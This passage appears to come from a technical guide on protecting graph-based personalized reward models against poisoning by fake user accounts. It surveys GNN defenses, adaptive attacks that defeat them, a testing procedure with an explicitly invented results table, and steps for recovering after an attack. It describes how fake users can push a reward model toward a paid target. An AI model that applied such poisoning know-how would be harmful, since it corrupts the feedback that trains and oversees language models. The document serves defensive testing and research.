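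The simplest defense is to remove doubtful links before training. Attackers of citation networks tend to link papers that have little in common, so Jaccard-GCN compares the words in two linked papers and deletes the link if the overlap is too small. The overlap is the number of words found in both papers divided by the number found in either. Two papers with ten words each and two in common have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11.

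In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues tested the Jaccard-GCN defense on the Cora citation network against an attacker who changed one to five edges of a chosen paper. Averaged over these attack sizes, with more weight on larger attacks, accuracy was 26% with the defense and 14% without it. The defense lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.7 percentage points.

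In a preference graph, an edge links a person to a text, so the operator would need a different test. The operator could delete a label that the user's other labels make unlikely. That might remove a fake user's one false label, but it would also remove an honest programmer's one unusual label.

Another method, GNNGuard, compares each node's embedding with its neighbors' in every round of message passing. It gives more weight to similar neighbors and ignores those that differ too much. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments on attacks and defenses. When attackers changed one edge before training, the most successful attack on Cora made an undefended GCN misclassify 33% of the targeted nodes, while the most successful attack on GNNGuard made it misclassify 10%. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural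 Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, found that GNNGuard lowered accuracy on clean data by about 2 percentage points.

On the Chameleon dataset, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge. Every attack failed because the model no longer used the graph. People with rare tastes could lose their neighbors in the same way, while a fake user who imitates a group would look similar to its members and receive more weight.

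Message passing can also take the median of each entry in neighbors' embeddings instead of their weighted average. Chen and colleagues found that adding one well-chosen edge changed the predicted class of about 80% of the nodes in Cora, while deleting one edge changed only 14%. Their switch to the median raised accuracy under attack, measured as before, from 14% to 31% and did not lower clean accuracy on any of four datasets.

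Later versions use a soft median, a weighted average that gives more weight to neighbors closer to the true median and is easier to train. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves that it has the same breakdown point as the median, one half. A related rule in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) had its largest relative gains where nodes had few edges, as they do in a preference graph.

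A median would probably protect user embeddings better than response embeddings. A few fake accounts can outnumber the honest labels on a response, but attackers can't add edges to an honest user. If that user has eight preferred responses, attackers would have to corrupt at least four of them. However, the median discards genuine variety in a user's preferences. If someone prefers six concise responses and two funny ones, their embedding may show no taste for humor.

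Adversarial training leaves the graph as it is. At each step, the training program finds the small change $\Delta$ to the embeddings that would increase the loss the most, then fits the labels both with and without that change:

$$L(\Theta) + \lambda L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the embeddings, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the changed version. A model trained this way should be less affected when fake users shift the embeddings.

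In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) propose PamaCF, a version of adversarial collaborative filtering that allows larger changes for users with larger embeddings. They tested it on recommenders attacked by fake users, so the results are the closest evidence for preference graphs. On check-in data from Gowalla, PamaCF reduced the target items' exposure by 53% when the fake profiles were random and by 68% under one optimized attack. It also improved recall on clean data from 11.4% to 13.5%.

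An older form of adversarial training more than doubled the targets' exposure under random profiles on a news dataset. If the training data already contains false labels, adversarial training may teach the model to fit them more firmly too. Other methods change different parts of the model during training, such as every hidden embedding in a graph network (*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

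### Why the tester must know the defense

The attackers in these tests generally did not design their attacks to get past the defense. An attacker who knows that Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar papers can add links between similar ones instead.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defenses into categories and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. They then designed attacks for each, with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defense. Measured robustness was 40% lower on average than under attacks designed for an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN). Almost half of the defenses did worse than having no defense. One of them, SVD-GCN, keeps only the graph's main patterns. Its accuracy on the Cora-ML citation network fell below 24% after the attackers changed 2% of the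 edges. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

For attacks on the whole graph, the researchers counted only accuracy above that of a model that ignores the graph. An operator can use the same standard, because a graph is not worth defending if predictions are better without it.

Hou and colleagues later ran informed attacks on a larger set of defenses. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML. In the last two columns, the attacker targets individual nodes and changes a number of edges equal to 50% or 200% of each target's edge count. Those columns show accuracy on the targeted nodes only, so the model without a graph has a different score there than in the other columns.

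| Model | No attack | 10% of all edges changed | Targeted nodes, 50% | Targeted nodes, 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 65.0% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Undefended GCN | 85.0% | 69.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 68.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 70.2% | 30.7% | 2.0% |
| Soft median | 85.0% | 75.5% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 69.3% |

The soft median helps against small attacks, but each false edge still pulls the result slightly, and the pulls add up. RUNG, the researchers' own method, avoids this by giving an edge a weight of

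$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where y is the difference between the two nodes' embeddings, adjusted for their degrees, and $\gamma$ is a cutoff. If $\gamma$ is 2, an edge with a difference of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.5, and an edge with a difference of 2 or more gets none.

RUNG forced attackers to use edges between similar nodes, which did much less damage. This protection may not carry over to a preference graph, because a fake user can resemble a group in everything except the target response. In these attacks, Hou's team changed edges mainly after training, so the table provides little evidence about false labels that have already altered the learned weights.

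Mujkanovic's team did not test adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier work had tested it in a flawed setting, and that it is among the best defenses against changes to a graph's edges when this flaw is corrected.

Ngo and colleagues (2026) did not include attacks tailored to a defense in their benchmark, but they found other ways tests can mislead. Undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of targeted nodes with many edges, while nodes with few edges were much more vulnerable. Most users of a personalized reward model have few edges, so a test on its most active users would make the model look safer than it is. Testers should also include simple attacks, because one that chose edges by degree and features, without optimization, was the most successful in 18 of 45 tests of poisoned models with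 defenses.

Mujkanovic's team published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defenses, and *GPromptShield* (2026) still uses about 2,700 of them. A defense that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing them all doesn't prove it is robust. Mujkanovic's team notes that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed against it.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that real attackers may be unable to rewrite arbitrary edges in the graph. Fake users can add labels only from their own accounts, so a realistic test should keep this restriction while giving the attacker full knowledge of the defense.

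### A test procedure

The following procedure uses the example threat model of 10,000 honest users with about 8 labels each.

1. Set aside the test labels before creating any fake users, and keep the same honest test users and labels in every run. Include people from each known taste group, people with few and many labels, and some who join only after training.
2. Train five clean copies with different random seeds. The differences between them show how much results vary by chance.
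3. Train poisoned copies with the same five seeds. Use 25, 100 and 500 fake users, and three attackers: one who labels filler pairs at random, one who knows the general design, and one who knows all the data and the defense. This makes 45 poisoned copies.
4. Add two control runs. In one, replace the fake users with the same number of extra honest users, to separate the effect of false labels from the effect of more data. In the other, use the 100 real programmers who support the target product.
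5. Repeat the test with each defense and with a model that has no graph. The fully informed attacker designs a new attack each time.
6. Decide before seeing the results how large a loss in any group would count as a failure.

Training 50 copies of a language model for every defense would take a lot of compute. For a model like CoPL, the operator could run every combination on the graph network, then train the language model only for the worst cases and a few random ones.

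The main measurement is the change in the target's score relative to the best other candidate:

$$\text{change} = (s_t - s_o)_{\text{poisoned}} - (s_t - s_o)_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the target's score and $s_o$ is the other candidate's. If a clean model scores them 1.2 and 1.5 and a poisoned one scores them 1.6 and 1.4, $s_t - s_o$ rises by 0.5, from $-0.3$ to $0.2$. A system that returns the highest-scoring answer would then return the target.

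The operator should also measure accuracy for each group, with a separate figure for pairs that contain the target kind of response.

Comparing the damage to honest users at different distances from the nearest fake user in the graph can show how it spread. In CoPL's sparser setting, with 100 fake users and randomly assigned pairs, about 22% of honest users share a pair with a fake user, which puts them two steps away. Nearly all the others are four steps away. If the damage is much greater at two steps, message passing probably spread most of it. If the damage is similar at both distances, shared weights are a more likely cause. Freezing one shared part at a time would help confirm the cause.

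To measure harm to new users, the operator can repeat the measurements after each user has given 2, 8 and 24 honest labels. This shows whether new users recover as they give more labels.

*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a library for recommenders that generates fake profiles, passes the data through a defense, trains the victim model and measures the results. Its settings control how much of the data the attacker sees. The library expects records of users and items, so an operator testing a reward model would have to add preference labels and a model that scores text.

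### A result that looks safe on average

**All figures in this table are invented.** They show accuracy on honest test labels after 100 fake users imitated programmers and promoted one paid software library. "Target pairs" are pairs in which one response recommends that library. The 20,000 labels do not include those from new programmers.

| Test users and pairs | Labels | Clean copy | Poisoned copy | Change in points |
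|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, all pairs | 20,000 | 63.0% | 62.7% | −0.3 |
| Programmers, all pairs | 2,000 | 63.2% | 60.3% | −2.9 |
| Programmers, target pairs | 200 | 65.0% | 40.0% | −25.0 |
| Programmers two steps from a fake user, target pairs | 50 | 66.0% | 28.0% | −38.0 |
| Programmers four steps from a fake user, target pairs | 150 | 64.7% | 44.0% | −20.7 |
| Other users, target pairs | 200 | 64.0% | 62.0% | −2.0 |
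| New programmers with two labels, target pairs | 200 | 58.0% | 31.0% | −27.0 |

If the clean copies differ from each other by up to 0.4 points, the change in overall accuracy is within the normal range, and an operator who looked only at the first row would approve the model. For programmers, the poisoned model is now wrong more often than right on target pairs, a problem that might look small from the group's 2.9-point drop. With 200 labels, chance could explain a difference of a few points, such as the one for other users, but not a difference of 25 points.

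Programmers four steps from a fake user still lose 20.7 points, so removing suspicious edges near the fake users would probably leave much of the damage. The operator should check whether programmers share an expert adapter that the false labels have changed. New programmers do slightly worse than existing ones, so the system should rely less on similar users' embeddings for them until they have given more labels.

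Suppose a defense raised the reward model's accuracy for programmers on target pairs from 40% to 60%, but lowered its accuracy for a small group of poets on clean data from 62% to 55%. The overall figure would also hide this drop. The operator therefore has to compare the clean copies with and without the defense, group by group, before deciding whether to use it.

### Recovering from an attack

An operator that suspects an attack on a live system should first quarantine the accounts involved, keeping their labels out of training and out of the graph without deleting them. The accounts can still use the service, so an honest user flagged by mistake keeps getting answers and loses only their influence over other people's answers. If the user appeals, the operator can restore the labels.

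Quarantine alone doesn't repair the model, because the false labels have already changed its weights. The operator can go back to a copy saved before the first suspicious label while it trains a new model. This works only if the operator has kept old copies and recorded when each account gave each label.

The new training run should start from that earlier copy or from scratch, and leave out the quarantined labels. In a system like CoPL, the operator also has to recompute all user and response embeddings, rerun the gate that assigns users to experts, and rebuild the embeddings of everyone who joined during the attack. If the operator used the poisoned rewards to train a language model, that model needs retraining too. Honest labels from the attack period can stay, but they may be unevenly distributed, because the poisoned model influenced which responses people saw and rated.

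The operator then has to check that the effect is gone, because removing most of the fake users may not be enough. In the earlier example, 100 fake users added 400 false labels to a group's 160 honest ones and raised support for the target from 30% to 80%. If the operator quarantines 90 of them, the other ten still contribute 40 false labels, and support is 88 out of 200, or 44%. The operator would have to quarantine 97 of the 100 to bring support down to 35%.

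A real service doesn't know exactly which users are honest, so it has no clean copy of the model for comparison. The best substitute is the copy saved before the attack, although tastes may have changed since then. The operator can compare the target's scores in the old and retrained models for each group and for new users. It should also train a few control models that, instead of leaving out the quarantined accounts, leave out the same number of randomly chosen accounts with similar numbers of labels. If the target's score falls only when the quarantined accounts are missing, they probably caused the increase. This doesn't prove they were fake, since removing honest supporters of the target would have the same effect.

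If the score remains high, the operator may have missed some fake accounts, kept a poisoned part of the model, or mistaken a real change in taste for an attack. To narrow down the cause, it can retrain the model from scratch using only labels from verified accounts. If the score then falls, the cause was probably remaining fake users or poisoned parameters. If it stays high, verified users probably do like the target response, although a coordinated campaign among them would produce the same result.
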